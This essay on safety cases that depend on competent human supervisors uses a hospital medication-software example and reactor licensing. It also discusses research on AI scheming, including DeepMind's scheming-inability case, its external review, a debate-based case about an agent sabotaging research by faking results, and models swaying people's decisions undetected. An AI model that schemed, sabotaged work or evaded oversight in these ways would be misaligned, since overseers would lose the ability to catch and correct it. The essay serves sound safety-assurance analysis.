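Carmakers have a similar problem, but they have tried to measure it. A car with automatic emergency braking may brake hard on an empty road because a sensor has misread a shadow. *Controllability* is the share of drivers who can avoid harm when a car malfunctions like this. Weitzel (2013), a dissertation on driver assistance, gives the classes used in ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of cars' electronics. At least 99% of drivers can usually avoid harm in class C1, at least 90% in C2, and fewer than 90% in C3.

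The class affects how strict the car's engineering requirements are. For hazards that are both very severe and very common, C3 leads to the strictest of four sets of requirements, C2 to the second strictest and C1 to the third. A company that overestimates its drivers may therefore also build less reliable electronics, much as Boeing's assumption about pilots lowered the requirements for MCAS.

In a controllability test, ordinary drivers who don't know what is coming meet the fault in a simulator or on a test track, and the tester records whether each one avoids the crash. Weitzel (2013), in *Objective Controllability Assessment for Unintended ADAS Reactions*, gives the number of drivers needed if all of them have to pass:

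n = log(1 − confidence) / log(required share)

For 95% confidence that at least 90% of drivers can cope, n is log(0.05) / log(0.9) = 28.4, so the company needs 29 drivers. For the same confidence that at least 99% can cope, it needs 299. The formula comes from the same reasoning as the 18% figure. If only 90% of drivers could cope, 29 drivers in a row would all pass less than 5% of the time.

A code of practice from 2009 calls for only 20 drivers to test for class C2. If all 20 pass, the result supports a claim that about 85% of drivers would pass. The code accepts this, although C2 begins at 90%. It describes a statistical proof for C1 as too much work, and Weitzel reports that experts commonly decide between C1 and C2 by judgment. Carmakers are therefore least likely to test for C1, the most demanding claim about drivers.

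Good systems often fail these tests too. The table shows the chance that every driver passes.

| True share of drivers who can cope | All 29 pass | All 299 pass |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | almost never |
| 95% | 23% | almost never |
| 99% | 75% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 74% |

A system that 99% of drivers can control still fails the 29-driver test a quarter of the time, even though the requirement is only 90%. One remedy is to test more people and allow one failure. If at most one of 46 drivers fails, the company can still claim with 95% confidence that at least 90% of drivers can control the system, and the 99% system passes this test 92% of the time.

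The company has to choose the rule before it starts testing. If it runs the 29-driver test three times on a system that only 95% of drivers can control, it has a 54% chance of passing at least once, and it could then report only that success. A certifying body should therefore see the plan beforehand and the results of every trial. The FDA already encourages companies to submit a draft test protocol before testing, though the purpose of its review is to check the method.

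Controllability results also depend on which situations the tester chooses. ISO 26262 assumes a driver in good condition, so the tests leave out drowsiness and alcohol. The standard doesn't mention distraction, although Weitzel argues that testers have to consider it because it directly affects reaction times. Weitzel also notes that describing situations in finer detail makes each one rarer and can therefore lower the required safety level. A software company could lower its required level in the same way by dividing overdoses into 200 kinds and calling each one negligible.

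A controllability test measures the share of drivers who can control a fault, because each driver can be surprised by it only once. A pharmacist's catch rate is instead the share of errors the pharmacist catches. If 29 pharmacists each catch the same seeded overdose, the company can claim that at least 90% of such pharmacists would catch that overdose in those conditions. To claim that they catch 90% of harmful drafts in general, it would have to test them on many different errors.

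### Weak supervisors who never turn up in the trial

Suppose 95% of qualifying pharmacists catch 97% of harmful drafts and the other 5% catch only half. The average catch rate is just under 95%, so the promise of one harmful order in 10,000 looks about right. But when one of the weaker pharmacists is on duty, one order in 1,000 does harm.

If 5% of pharmacists are weak supervisors, a trial with 15 randomly chosen pharmacists has a 46% chance of including none of them (0.95¹⁵). The company needs 59 participants for a 95% chance of including at least one. The trial may still fail to identify a weak pharmacist who takes part. If each participant sees only two seeded errors, a pharmacist who catches half of such errors has a 25% chance of catching both.

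The company can improve its chances of finding problems by recruiting pharmacists who are likely to struggle, such as those back from a long absence or at the end of a night shift. The trial's plain average will then understate how well pharmacists as a whole perform, so the company has to reweight it.

### Why 1,000 results may count as 170

A company might prefer to test 20 pharmacists with 50 seeded errors each, which gives 1,000 results, but those results are not independent. If a pharmacist misses one overdose because she doesn't check patients' weights, she will probably miss the next one too, so her later results partly repeat her earlier ones.

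Statisticians measure this repetition with a correlation ρ between results from the same person. With m results from each person and N results altogether, the equivalent number of independent results is

N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

At an average catch rate of 95%, a correlation of 0.1 means that individual pharmacists' true rates vary with a standard deviation of about seven percentage points, which is plausible given how much radiologists and programmers differ. With m = 50, the formula gives 1,000 / 5.9, or about 170.

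More errors for the same 20 people would hardly help. With 500 each, the company would have 10,000 results, worth 196 independent ones, and the number can never rise above 200. It would do much better to spread the same 1,000 errors over more people:

| Pharmacists | Seeded errors each | Equivalent independent results | Chance of including no weak pharmacist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 170 | 36% |
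| 100 | 10 | 526 | 0.6% |
| 200 | 5 | 714 | under 0.01% |

The last column again assumes that 5% of pharmacists are weak. The middle row may be the best compromise, because ten errors are enough to learn something about each pharmacist. A pharmacist who catches half of all harmful drafts would catch seven or fewer out of ten about 95% of the time. One who catches 97% would score that low only about once in 350 tests.

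The errors in a trial can be too similar to each other, just as the pharmacists can. If a tester creates 50 overdoses by moving the decimal point in each prescription, the trial measures how well pharmacists notice misplaced decimal points. The seeded errors need to differ in drug, cause and how they look on screen, and a careful analysis allows for differences between errors as well as between pharmacists.

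Differences between reviewers may not be a problem when the reviewer is an AI. If the guarantee names one model with fixed instructions, it covers only that supervisor, and a tester can run the model on half a million drafts. But copies of the model don't count as extra reviewers, and repeated errors matter even more than with human reviewers, because a model that misses one misplaced decimal point may miss them all.

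### When almost every alarm is false

Harmful drafts are rare in ordinary work. If 200 of 100,000 drafts are harmful, a pharmacist who rejects 95% of harmful drafts and 5% of harmless ones will reject 190 harmful drafts and 4,990 harmless ones. Only about 4% of her 5,180 rejections are justified.

At 2,000 orders a day, the hospital's pharmacists would wrongly reject about 100 drafts to stop fewer than four harmful ones. If each mistake takes up five minutes for both a doctor and a pharmacist, the doctors together lose more than eight hours a day, and so do the pharmacists. Doctors will complain, and the pharmacists will learn that their suspicions are nearly always wrong. The FDA's sample analyses include a case in which a user ignores a real overheating warning because the device has given so many false ones. People can start to ignore their own doubts in a similar way.

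*Signal detection theory* explains what such a pharmacist is likely to do. It has separate measures for how well she can tell harmful drafts from harmless ones and for how suspicious she has to be before she rejects a draft. Langer and colleagues cite earlier work in which two of them applied the theory to human oversight.

In the simplest version, every draft arouses some amount of suspicion. For harmless drafts the amounts follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For harmful drafts the curve has the same width but a mean of d. The pharmacist rejects any draft that arouses more suspicion than her threshold k. Then

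catch rate = Φ(d − k) and false-alarm rate = Φ(−k)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A larger d means a more skilful pharmacist, and a larger k means a more reluctant one. A catch rate of 95% with 5% false alarms corresponds to d = 3.29 and k = 1.645. If she keeps her skill but grows more reluctant to reject, this happens:

| False alarms | Catch rate | Rejections that are justified | Harmful orders |
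|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 4% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 83% | 14% | 1 in 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 58% | 54% | 1 in 1,200 |

The pharmacists in the top and bottom rows are equally good at telling the drafts apart. Colleagues would probably rate the one in the bottom row more highly, since more than half of her rejections are right, but she lets eight times as many harmful orders reach patients.

A catch rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a supervisor who rejects every draft catches 100% of the harmful ones. A trial should report both rates, and the hospital has to be willing to accept the false-alarm rate.

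### Why frequent errors flatter the supervisor

Testers usually raise the error rate far above its level in real work, as in the mammography experiments, because otherwise they would wait weeks to see an error. Supervisors may then be more suspicious in the trial than at work.

Signal detection theory gives an idea of how much this could matter. If a pharmacist knows how common harmful drafts are, the threshold that serves her best is

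k = d/2 + ln(β)/d

where β is the number of harmless drafts for each harmful one, divided by the number of false alarms that she considers as bad as one miss. Say that she considers a miss four times as bad as a false alarm. In a trial where one draft in five is harmful, there are four harmless drafts for each harmful one, so β is 1. Her threshold is then 1.645, and she catches 95%. On the ward there are 499 harmless drafts for each harmful one, so β is about 125. Her best threshold rises to 3.11 and her catch rate falls to 57%, although she is just as skilful and just as rested.

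A pharmacist who considers a miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm does better, but her catch rate still falls from over 99% in the trial to 88% on the ward. That would mean one harmful order in about 4,000, whereas the trial would have led the hospital to expect fewer than one in 100,000.

These figures come from a model of an ideal decision-maker, and real pharmacists may adjust their thresholds less than it predicts. The model also leaves out fatigue and boredom, which would lower the catch rate further. Still, it is fairly clear that a trial in which errors are common will tend to overstate the catch rate.

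Testing with one harmful draft in five also means that the pharmacist's rejections will be justified more often in the test than at work. If she catches 95% of harmful drafts and wrongly rejects 5% of safe ones, 83% of her rejections are justified in the test, but only 4% are on the ward, where harmful drafts are much rarer.

Seeding errors at the real rate takes a lot of reviewing time. At 40 drafts an hour, a pharmacist meets one harmful draft every 12.5 hours, so showing her 50 would take 625 hours, or 104 six-hour shifts. Spreading 1,000 errors over 200 pharmacists reduces this to 62.5 hours each, but the total is still 12,500 hours.

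A cheaper plan is to test at two or three different error rates. One group of pharmacists might see an error in one of every 10 drafts, a second in one of every 50, and a third in one of every 200. If all three catch about the same share, the company has some reason to believe the result will carry over to one in 500. If the share falls steadily as errors get rarer, the company should assume it falls further on the ward. The participants shouldn't know the rate or whether a particular session contains errors. Otherwise they will expect errors, just as Boeing's test pilots knew which fault was coming.

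### From the trial to the promise

Suppose the company tests 20 pharmacists with 50 errors each and they catch exactly 950 of the 1,000. The trial could easily have given this result even if the true catch rate were slightly below 95%, so it doesn't justify reporting a rate of 95% and promising one harmful order in 10,000.

A safer figure is the lowest catch rate still reasonably compatible with the results. If the 1,000 results were independent, the company could claim a catch rate of at least 93.7% with 95% confidence. Because they are equivalent to only about 170 independent results, it can claim at least about 91.5%. To support a claim of 95%, the 20 pharmacists would have to catch about 98% of the seeded errors. With 200 pharmacists and five errors each, about 96.5% would be enough.

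The software's own error rate is uncertain too. If specialists examine 50,000 old drafts and find 100 harmful ones, the best estimate is one in 500, but the true rate could be as high as one in 423 at the same level of confidence. Putting the two cautious figures into the formula for harm gives

h = (1/423) × (1 − 0.915) ≈ 1/5,000

So a trial that seemed to confirm the promise of one harmful order in 10,000 supports a promise of only one in 5,000. The company can be at least 90% confident in this figure, because each of the two limits has a 5% chance of being wrong. The figure holds only if the trial reproduced the real frequency of errors, or if that frequency made no difference.

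The calculation also assumes that the seeded errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. The company could take them from the software's past mistakes, which is better than inventing them. But the mistakes in the hospital's records are mostly ones that somebody noticed, so pharmacists will do well on a test that uses only those. To find the mistakes that everybody missed, specialists have to review a random sample of approved drafts, with the full patient record and plenty of time.

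## Writing and reviewing a safety case that assumes a competent supervisor

The hospital trial supported a promise of about one harmful order in 5,000, with no margin. The company now has to turn that promise into a safety case that outsiders can check. The easy way is to report the software tests in detail and mention in the introduction that a competent pharmacist reviews every draft.

The argument would then depend mostly on that sentence of background. If the software drafts a harmful order once in 500 and the promised rate is one in 5,000, the pharmacist has to stop nine out of ten harmful drafts. Reviewers look for evidence that supports the claims in a safety case but tend to take the background as given, so they might never ask whether she stops that many.

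The safety case should therefore include a claim about the pharmacist. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses a notation in which every claim must rest on evidence or smaller claims, with an argument for why these are enough. When a claim is split into smaller ones, it usually also needs a *side-claim* that explains why they are sufficient together. A *defeater* is a possible fact that, if true, would make the evidence invalid or insufficient.

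### A short case for the pharmacist

The top claim is that *on this hospital's adult wards, with version 3 of the software, fewer than one order in 5,000 reaches a nurse with a harmful error, averaged over a month.* All the evidence below is invented. In the example, it comes from a second round of tests, which the company ran after improving the software and recruiting more pharmacists.

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
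|---|---|---|
| 1. The software drafts a harmful order at most once in 500. | Specialists examined 50,000 drafts and found 80 harmful ones, so the rate is probably no more than one in 519. | The specialists overlooked some harmful drafts. |
| 2. Pharmacists who meet the specification catch at least 90% of harmful drafts. | On ordinary shifts, 200 pharmacists caught 930 of 1,000 seeded errors, which supports a catch rate of at least 91%. | The seeded errors were easier to spot than real ones. |
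| 3. This hospital's pharmacists and working conditions meet the specification whenever the software is running. | Three months of staff records, rotas and software logs | Pharmacists share logins, so the logs are wrong about who was working. |
| 4. No order reaches a nurse without a pharmacist's approval, and a rejection always stops the order. | 3,000 scripted rejections, and tests of what happens when the network fails | Nurses act on spoken orders in emergencies. |
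| 5. Pharmacists' own changes make at most one order in 38,000 harmful. | Specialists examined 5,700 correct drafts that pharmacists had changed, and found no harmful changes. | The specialists judged the new orders but not the harm from delay. |

Claim 5 is easy to forget. With one harmful draft in 500 and a catch rate of exactly 90%, the errors that pharmacists miss already use up the whole allowance of one in 5,000. There is no room for a pharmacist who "corrects" a safe dose into a dangerous one. The test results are slightly better than the minimum, and that creates the room:

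(1/519) × (1 − 0.91) + 1/38,000 ≈ 1/5,007

The evidence for claim 5 assumes that pharmacists wrongly change 5% of drafts, so a rate of one harmful order in 38,000 means that one in 1,900 of those changes is harmful. Three of the figures are statistical limits, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, so the company can be at least 85% confident in the total.

The case also needs a side-claim that the errors in the trial resemble the errors the software makes, because otherwise multiplying the two rates makes no sense. If the seeded errors were all overdoses and half of the software's errors are missing drugs, the 91% applies to only the other half.

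The top claim is also an average, so it can be true for the month even if a weak pharmacist lets through far more than one harmful order in 5,000 on her shifts. The company should disclose this, because a patient admitted on her shift would probably want to know.

### Recording what could defeat it

*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 46 papers and found that safety engineers record defeaters inconsistently, often without the reasoning behind them. An auditor who finds a doubt marked "resolved" can't tell who resolved it or how. The paper proposes a standard card that covers what the defeater is, who found it and when, where in the system it applies, why it matters and how to deal with it. In one example, the claim that a small drone can fly safely in current winds fails if there is unexpected turbulence higher up.

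A card for the medication software might look like this:

| | |
|---|---|
| **What** | Pharmacists on night shifts approve 4% of drafts within 15 seconds, too fast to read them. In the trial the figure was 1%. |
| **Who** | The night pharmacy manager, using the software log |
| **When** | Week 6 of the pilot, software version 3 |
| **Where** | Claim 2, night shifts only |
| **Why** | If pharmacists catch nothing in drafts they don't read, the catch rate at night falls to 88%. Missed errors alone then harm one order in 4,400. |
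| **How** | The software passes the queue to a second pharmacist when fast approvals exceed 1%. Remaining risk: somebody may leave a draft open without reading it. |

The last row matters most to a reviewer because the fix doesn't completely remove the problem. Someone with the authority must accept what remains, and the case should name that person. Gohar and colleagues have tried their cards on only two systems and haven't yet studied whether the cards help the people who use them, but even a spreadsheet with these six entries would be better than marking a problem "resolved".

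A safety case also has to state when it stops applying. Some failures suspend the pharmacist case for a while. If two people are off sick and the caseload goes over the limit, claim 3 is false for that shift and the promise doesn't cover it. Other changes void the whole case until somebody repeats the tests:

- a new version of the software or of the model inside it;
- a redesigned screen, or one that no longer displays the kidney results;
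- use on a children's ward;
- a defeater that breaks the promise and that nobody can answer.

This list has to include improved versions of the software. Suppose version 4 halves the rate of harmful drafts to one in 1,000, but pharmacists catch only 75% of them because they now rarely see an error. One order in 4,000 would then cause harm, which breaks the promise even though every software test would show an improvement.

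### Google DeepMind's case and its reviewers

Developers of *frontier* models, the most capable general-purpose models, have also begun to publish safety cases. Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025) that the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model was almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by *scheming*, or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues analyzed that argument step by step in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

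According to the original argument, a scheming model would need both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of its own situation to do severe harm, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these. The evidence was five tests of stealth and 11 of situational awareness.

Phuong and colleagues reasoned that ordinary oversight of employees has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company. If a company oversees an AI system about as closely, the system would need the same rare skill to succeed. This argument appeals to developers because it avoids the much harder task of proving that the model has good goals. But it works only if the oversight is as good as assumed.

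Six people reviewed the case, each working about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in all. They came from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, the non-profit SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. Some had not worked on safety cases before. DeepMind clarified the top claim before the review started and had a chance to comment on a draft, but otherwise had little contact with the reviewers.

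Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts. The team then checked the logic of every step, looked up the cited literature, worked out ways the model could do harm, and judged how strongly the test results supported the claims. They also wrote three *counter-cases*, structured arguments that the original case doesn't establish its conclusion.

The reviewers called the evaluations thoughtful and commended the decision to publish them as open source. They also thought that, compared with most public justifications for releasing a frontier model, the case was unusually explicit about its structure, its reliance on tests and some of its own weaknesses.

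One counter-case concerns human oversight, which the reviewers describe as "asserted, not demonstrated". The diagram of the original argument includes the claim that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm, and labels the evidence for it "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found no formal threat modelling or worked examples, only a short paragraph with the comparison to employees. The paper also didn't specify who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can intervene, or who can shut the model down. It was unclear whether "internal deployment" meant Google DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

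The comparison with employees is also weak because an AI system can work faster than a person and produce more than anybody can review, and many copies of it can make the same mistake at once. Phuong and colleagues had already listed several such problems as possible defeaters, including the risk that companies would oversee AI less strictly to save money, but did not answer them. In one of their own tests, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection, which counts against the assumption.

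The historical examples in the counter-case are less convincing. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital over $460 million in 45 minutes. Both examples show that ordinary controls can let one disastrous change through, but nobody was hiding anything, so they don't show how well those controls detect deliberate sabotage. The Knight Capital loss is also below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. The third example, a trader at the French bank Société Générale who concealed enormous unauthorised bets, fits better. A defender of the original could reply that he was one of the few highly skilled exceptions, but a claim about "all but the most skilled" is hard to test if counterexamples can be dismissed this way.

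The reviewers judged the paper by the standard for deciding to deploy a model, though they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it for that or meant it as research. If it was research, some of the criticism is harsh. The criticism of the oversight premise holds either way, because the paper promised evidence for that premise and didn't provide any. The reviewers suggest measuring how well the human reviewers and automatic monitors perform in realistic conditions against a system that is trying to get past them, and showing that the layers of oversight are independent. This is much the same as asking for claim 2 in the pharmacist case.

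A customer who builds on a frontier model also has this problem. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) imagined a robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent and reuses DeepMind's safety case as one component of its own. They withdrew the assumption about oversight. That seems right, because the robotics company would supply its own supervisors, and nothing DeepMind knows about its own staff applies to them. They also had to consider faulty code in robots the company has already shipped, because switching off the agent wouldn't recall it.

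### When the supervisors are judges of a debate

Buhl and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, include claims about the supervisor in their safety case from the start. The safety case is only a sketch, and much of its evidence doesn't exist yet. It covers an AI agent, somewhat more capable than people, that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results.

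People can't reliably check such an agent's work directly, so the developers would train it through debate, in which two AI systems argue about whether an answer is right and a judge's decision determines their rewards. To save effort, the debaters keep narrowing the dispute to one smaller question, and the judge rules only on the last one. If honest answers win, training should make the agent honest.

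The case rests on four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays well makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps that share small while the agent is in use.
4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm with so few mistakes.

Claim 2 covers the supervisors. Buhl and colleagues assume that human judgements "sufficiently reliably reward correct answers" across the questions that reach the judges. The judges can make some mistakes, as long as those mistakes aren't all in the same direction. Random mistakes should cancel out over a long training run, but if judges consistently fall for confident language, the agent will learn to use it.

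Training needs far more judgements than people could make, so an AI model would imitate the human judges. The assumption therefore has two parts: that the human judges' systematic error is limited, and that the imitating model adds only limited systematic error.

Buhl and colleagues propose trial debates as evidence for the claim about people. In mathematics, developers could compare the judges' decisions with known answers. Where answers aren't known, they could at least check that the decisions look reasonable and avoid familiar biases. The sketch lists three defeaters for this evidence: good judgement in mathematics may not carry over to other subjects, people may have unknown biases, and nobody has established how low the error has to be. For the claim about the imitation, the main worry is that the AI judge might scheme. They propose to answer this with evidence that it lacks the ability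 to scheme, the kind of argument DeepMind made about Gemini.

Claim 4 suggests one way to estimate how low the error has to be. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run and needs at least 50 bad ones to sabotage a research paper. If 1% of its actions are bad, it takes about ten bad actions, far too few for sabotage. At 6% it takes about 60, and the argument fails. If the agent's rate of bad actions matched the judges' rate of systematic error, the developers would need to keep that error rate well under 5%. In reality, one wrong ruling might lead to many bad actions or none, and someone would have to measure the effect.

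The experimental evidence at the time was limited. Debate had helped judges when the debaters had information the judges lacked, but not when both had roughly the same information. Newer experiments with weaker AI judges are also mixed, since a critic helped some pairs of models a lot and others hardly at all. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the argument isn't strong with current techniques, and they expect good human input to be among the hardest parts to secure.

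Three of the four people who wrote the sketch also co-wrote *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) a year later. The paper points out that debate and similar methods assume one person can give a clear, correct judgement on each small question, which isn't always possible. In its example, experts who have all the facts may still disagree about how relevant an experiment on a *model organism*, a model that researchers have deliberately given a flaw, is to whether the next AI system is scheming. Breaking up the problem still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but we don't yet know whether that is true for this kind of research.

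In the hospital too, the catch rate is well defined only for errors that experts agree on. If half of experienced pharmacists would accept a certain dose for a frail patient and half would reject it, nobody can say whether approving it counts as a miss. The company could report disputed drafts separately or ask a panel to settle them before the trial. It shouldn't quietly drop them, because they may be the hardest cases.

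Bowkis and colleagues also warn against treating pieces of evidence as independent when they share an assumption. Ten reassuring papers are much weaker evidence than they seem if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave. The pharmacist case has this weakness, since the specialists who count the harmful drafts trained in the same way as the pharmacists who have to catch them. Suppose one draft in 400 is harmful, but a fifth of those look fine to both groups. The specialists will report one in 500, and a trial based on errors they recognise may show a catch rate of 90%. Together these figures suggest that one order in 5,000 does harm. But the pharmacists actually catch only 72% of the harmful drafts, so the true rate is about one in 1,400. Examining more drafts in the same way would not reveal this, but following up what happened to the patients might.

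### Do frontier safety cases describe the workplace?

Engineers who write safety cases for aircraft and hospitals have complained that the AI versions leave out too much of the system's surroundings. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) agree that the new literature is valuable but object that it mostly justifies a finished system at release. In their field, work on a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is scrapped. They write that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in testing.

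A company that starts its safety case before the software is finished can question whether pharmacists should have to catch nine in ten harmful drafts, and perhaps block the worst overdoses automatically. If it starts after the software is finished, it can only argue that pharmacists will cope.

Feakins and colleagues also criticise an earlier paper for implying that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for less capable systems. They suggest instead that the more capable and opaque a system is, the more it needs a safe organisation around it. This is hard to dispute for a system that depends on supervision, because the organisation decides how many drafts the pharmacist has to read and what happens to her if she rejects too many.

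The BIG Argument, which shares an author with that critique, makes a similar complaint. Habli and colleagues write that frontier safety cases consider what a model can do "in isolation of a specific deployment environment". They want developers to argue explicitly that human oversight works, as they would for any other safeguard. In one of their examples, from intensive care, the official procedure requires a written prescription before a nurse gives a drug, but in an emergency a doctor may give the order verbally and write the prescription later. This exception is the defeater to claim 4 in the pharmacist case. A company that read only the hospital's procedures would never find it, and responding to it by having the software block every unwritten order could delay treatment for the sickest patients.

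Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) go further in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*. They want engineers to stop trying to make models themselves trustworthy and instead build systems that use untrusted models safely, with outside checks. But Habli and colleagues consider tests of the model essential as well, because some abilities, such as hiding behaviour during tests or undermining oversight, are worrying wherever a company uses the model. Their position seems better for supervised systems, since a test of whether a model can talk people into bad decisions is also evidence about how much its supervisors can catch.

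The complaint about missing context fits DeepMind's case well, since the reviewers couldn't establish who would use the model or who would watch it, but it fits the debate sketch less well. Buhl and colleagues describe an offline data centre where the agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, before the developers reset everything. They say much less about the judges. They leave the number of judges and the kind of people they should be to future research, although claim 2 depends on them.

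### Questions for the reviewer

The team noticed many of the problems in DeepMind's case on first reading. They write that, with closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information before spending more time on it. A reviewer can do the same with a supervisor assumption by starting with the questions that need no data.

1. **Where is the supervisor in the argument?** Set the catch rate to zero and see what happens to the top claim. If it fails, the supervisor needs a claim and evidence of her own.
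2. **Who supervises, and what can they stop?** The person who sets the task, the person who reviews the output and the person who can shut the system down may be three different people.
3. **How good does the supervision have to be?** The case should give a number, derived from the top claim, and compare it with a measured result.
4. **Does the evidence come from people supervising this system?** A comparison with employees, or with users of another product, is a reason to run a test and can't replace one.
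5. **What happens when the system is persuasive or misleading?** Results with a cooperative system don't answer this.
6. **Who else would miss what the supervisor misses?** This includes the people who wrote the test, and any AI system that helped to build the monitors.
7. **Which cases do competent supervisors disagree about?** Ask how the company counted them.
8. **What do people do when the official procedure is too slow?** Somebody has to go and watch.
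9. **Which changes void the case, and who would notice them?** "A significant update" is too vague, but a version number is clear.
10. **Who accepted the remaining defeaters?** There should be a name, an estimate of the risk and a reason for accepting it.

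## Licensing and training supervisors so that the assumption holds

A safety case that assumes a competent pharmacist is easier to defend if nobody else may do the job. A hospital chooses its pharmacists, and a regulator can narrow that choice by requiring a licence, whereas the maker of an insulin pump has to design for whoever wears it.

US law already relies on licensed supervisors to make some medical devices safe. A device must normally come with directions that a layperson could follow safely. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Prescription devices* (2024) exempts a device from this requirement if it is "not safe except under the supervision of a practitioner licensed by law", because nobody could write adequate directions for it. The seller may then supply it only to such a practitioner or on a practitioner's order, according to the rule's conditions as FindLaw reproduces them.

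This is a supervisor-dependent guarantee in law, but a weak one. It relies on a general professional licence, so the practitioner needn't have passed any test on the device. Supervision can also be distant, since a doctor who prescribes an automated insulin pump isn't watching when it miscalculates a dose overnight. A similar rule for the medication software would keep unqualified people from using it, but the hospital still wouldn't know which of its qualified pharmacists miss a third of the overdoses.

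### How the United States licenses reactor operators

Nuclear operators need a much narrower licence. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Operators' Licenses* (1987), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses everyone who works a reactor's controls and the senior operators who direct them. The company that runs the plant must request the candidate's examination and show that the candidate has completed the company's training. The candidate must also have made at least five significant changes to the reactor's power or reactivity, on the real controls or on a simulator of that plant.

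The NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* describes three tests, and a candidate has to pass them all:

1. **A written paper.** It lasts up to six hours and samples 14 subjects, from reactor physics to emergency procedures. The pass mark is 80%, and examiners don't round up.
2. **A walkthrough of 15 tasks.** Most take place in the control room or simulator and the rest out in the plant. Some have a time limit that the plant has checked beforehand, and a candidate who exceeds it fails that task.
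3. **Two or three simulator scenarios.** Each lasts 60 to 90 minutes, and the candidate works as one member of a crew.

Examiners are strict about help from other people. If a candidate starts to make a mistake in the simulator and a colleague corrects it, the examiner marks the mistake as if it had happened. A candidate who notices a colleague's mistake and lets it stand may share the blame. In the walkthrough, candidates can ask the examiner to double-check a step, as they would ask a colleague at work, but the examiner only acknowledges the request, whether the step is right or wrong. A test for pharmacists needs similar rules, because a pharmacist who approves an overdose and trusts the nurse to query it has not caught the error.

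A successful candidate gets a licence for that plant and for specified controls only. It expires after six years, or earlier if the operator leaves the company. To go on working, the operator also has to:

- work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter, or else do 40 hours under another operator's direction before returning;
- have a medical examination every two years and take part in drug and alcohol testing;
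- complete a requalification programme at least every two years, which includes a written examination, and pass an operating test every year.

Requalification makes operators practise for emergencies that almost never occur on an ordinary shift. They rehearse losses of coolant, electrical power and cooling water every year, unless the NRC has approved a different programme. When the NRC runs the requalification test itself, it is shorter than the original test, with five tasks and two scenarios of about an hour each.

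The company must also keep the simulator accurate by testing it throughout its life and correcting any differences from the plant. When trainees use it for their five required changes, it has to model the plant's most recent load of fuel. A hospital that trained its pharmacists on last year's version of the software would fall well short of this standard.

The system has a conflict of interest, because power companies may set and mark their own candidates' written examinations. The NRC has to approve the questions first and can take over the setting and marking. Candidates who fail must wait two months before reapplying, or six months after a second failure and two years after each later one. Each new application must state what extra training they have had.

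Airline pilots likewise need a *type rating*, a qualification for one type of aircraft, and regular checks in a simulator. The 737 MAX shows how this can go wrong. It shared a type rating with the previous 737, so pilots could switch to it after a short computer course, without simulator training. Their manuals did not explain MCAS. Somebody has to decide when two versions of a product are similar enough to share a licence, and the seller has a strong interest in that decision.

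### When a plant doesn't need licensed individuals

Some new reactors may be safe without any action by their operators, so it would make little sense to license those operators in the same way as operators whose actions keep a reactor safe. The NRC now has optional rules that allow for this difference. They took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*.

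The Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* requires the company's analysis to show that the plant would meet its safety criteria even if nobody acted to control an accident. It also requires that credible human errors cannot disable the safety features. The law firm Perkins Coie explains that "generally licensed" operators replace individually licensed ones at plants that meet these conditions.

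In effect, the NRC assumes the operator contributes nothing and checks whether the plant is still safe. The medication software would fail this check because, without a pharmacist, one order in 500 would cause harm, ten times the promised limit of one in 5,000.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs* requires the company to train and retest generally licensed operators through NRC-approved programmes. Anyone who fails a retest must stop operating until they have retrained and passed. So the NRC wants operators to be competent even when a safety analysis doesn't rely on them to prevent harm.

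### Supervisors of driverless vehicles and medical AI

Germany requires driverless vehicles to have a "technical supervisor", whom JD Supra describes as a natural person who can switch off the driving function and approve alternative manoeuvres. The vehicle doesn't depend on that person to notice danger in time. Under the German Road Traffic Act, quoted in Fischer (2025), a vehicle that could continue only by breaking a traffic rule must first put itself into a minimal-risk state and then suggest manoeuvres to the supervisor. For example, if a parked lorry blocks the lane, the vehicle might stop and propose crossing the solid line.

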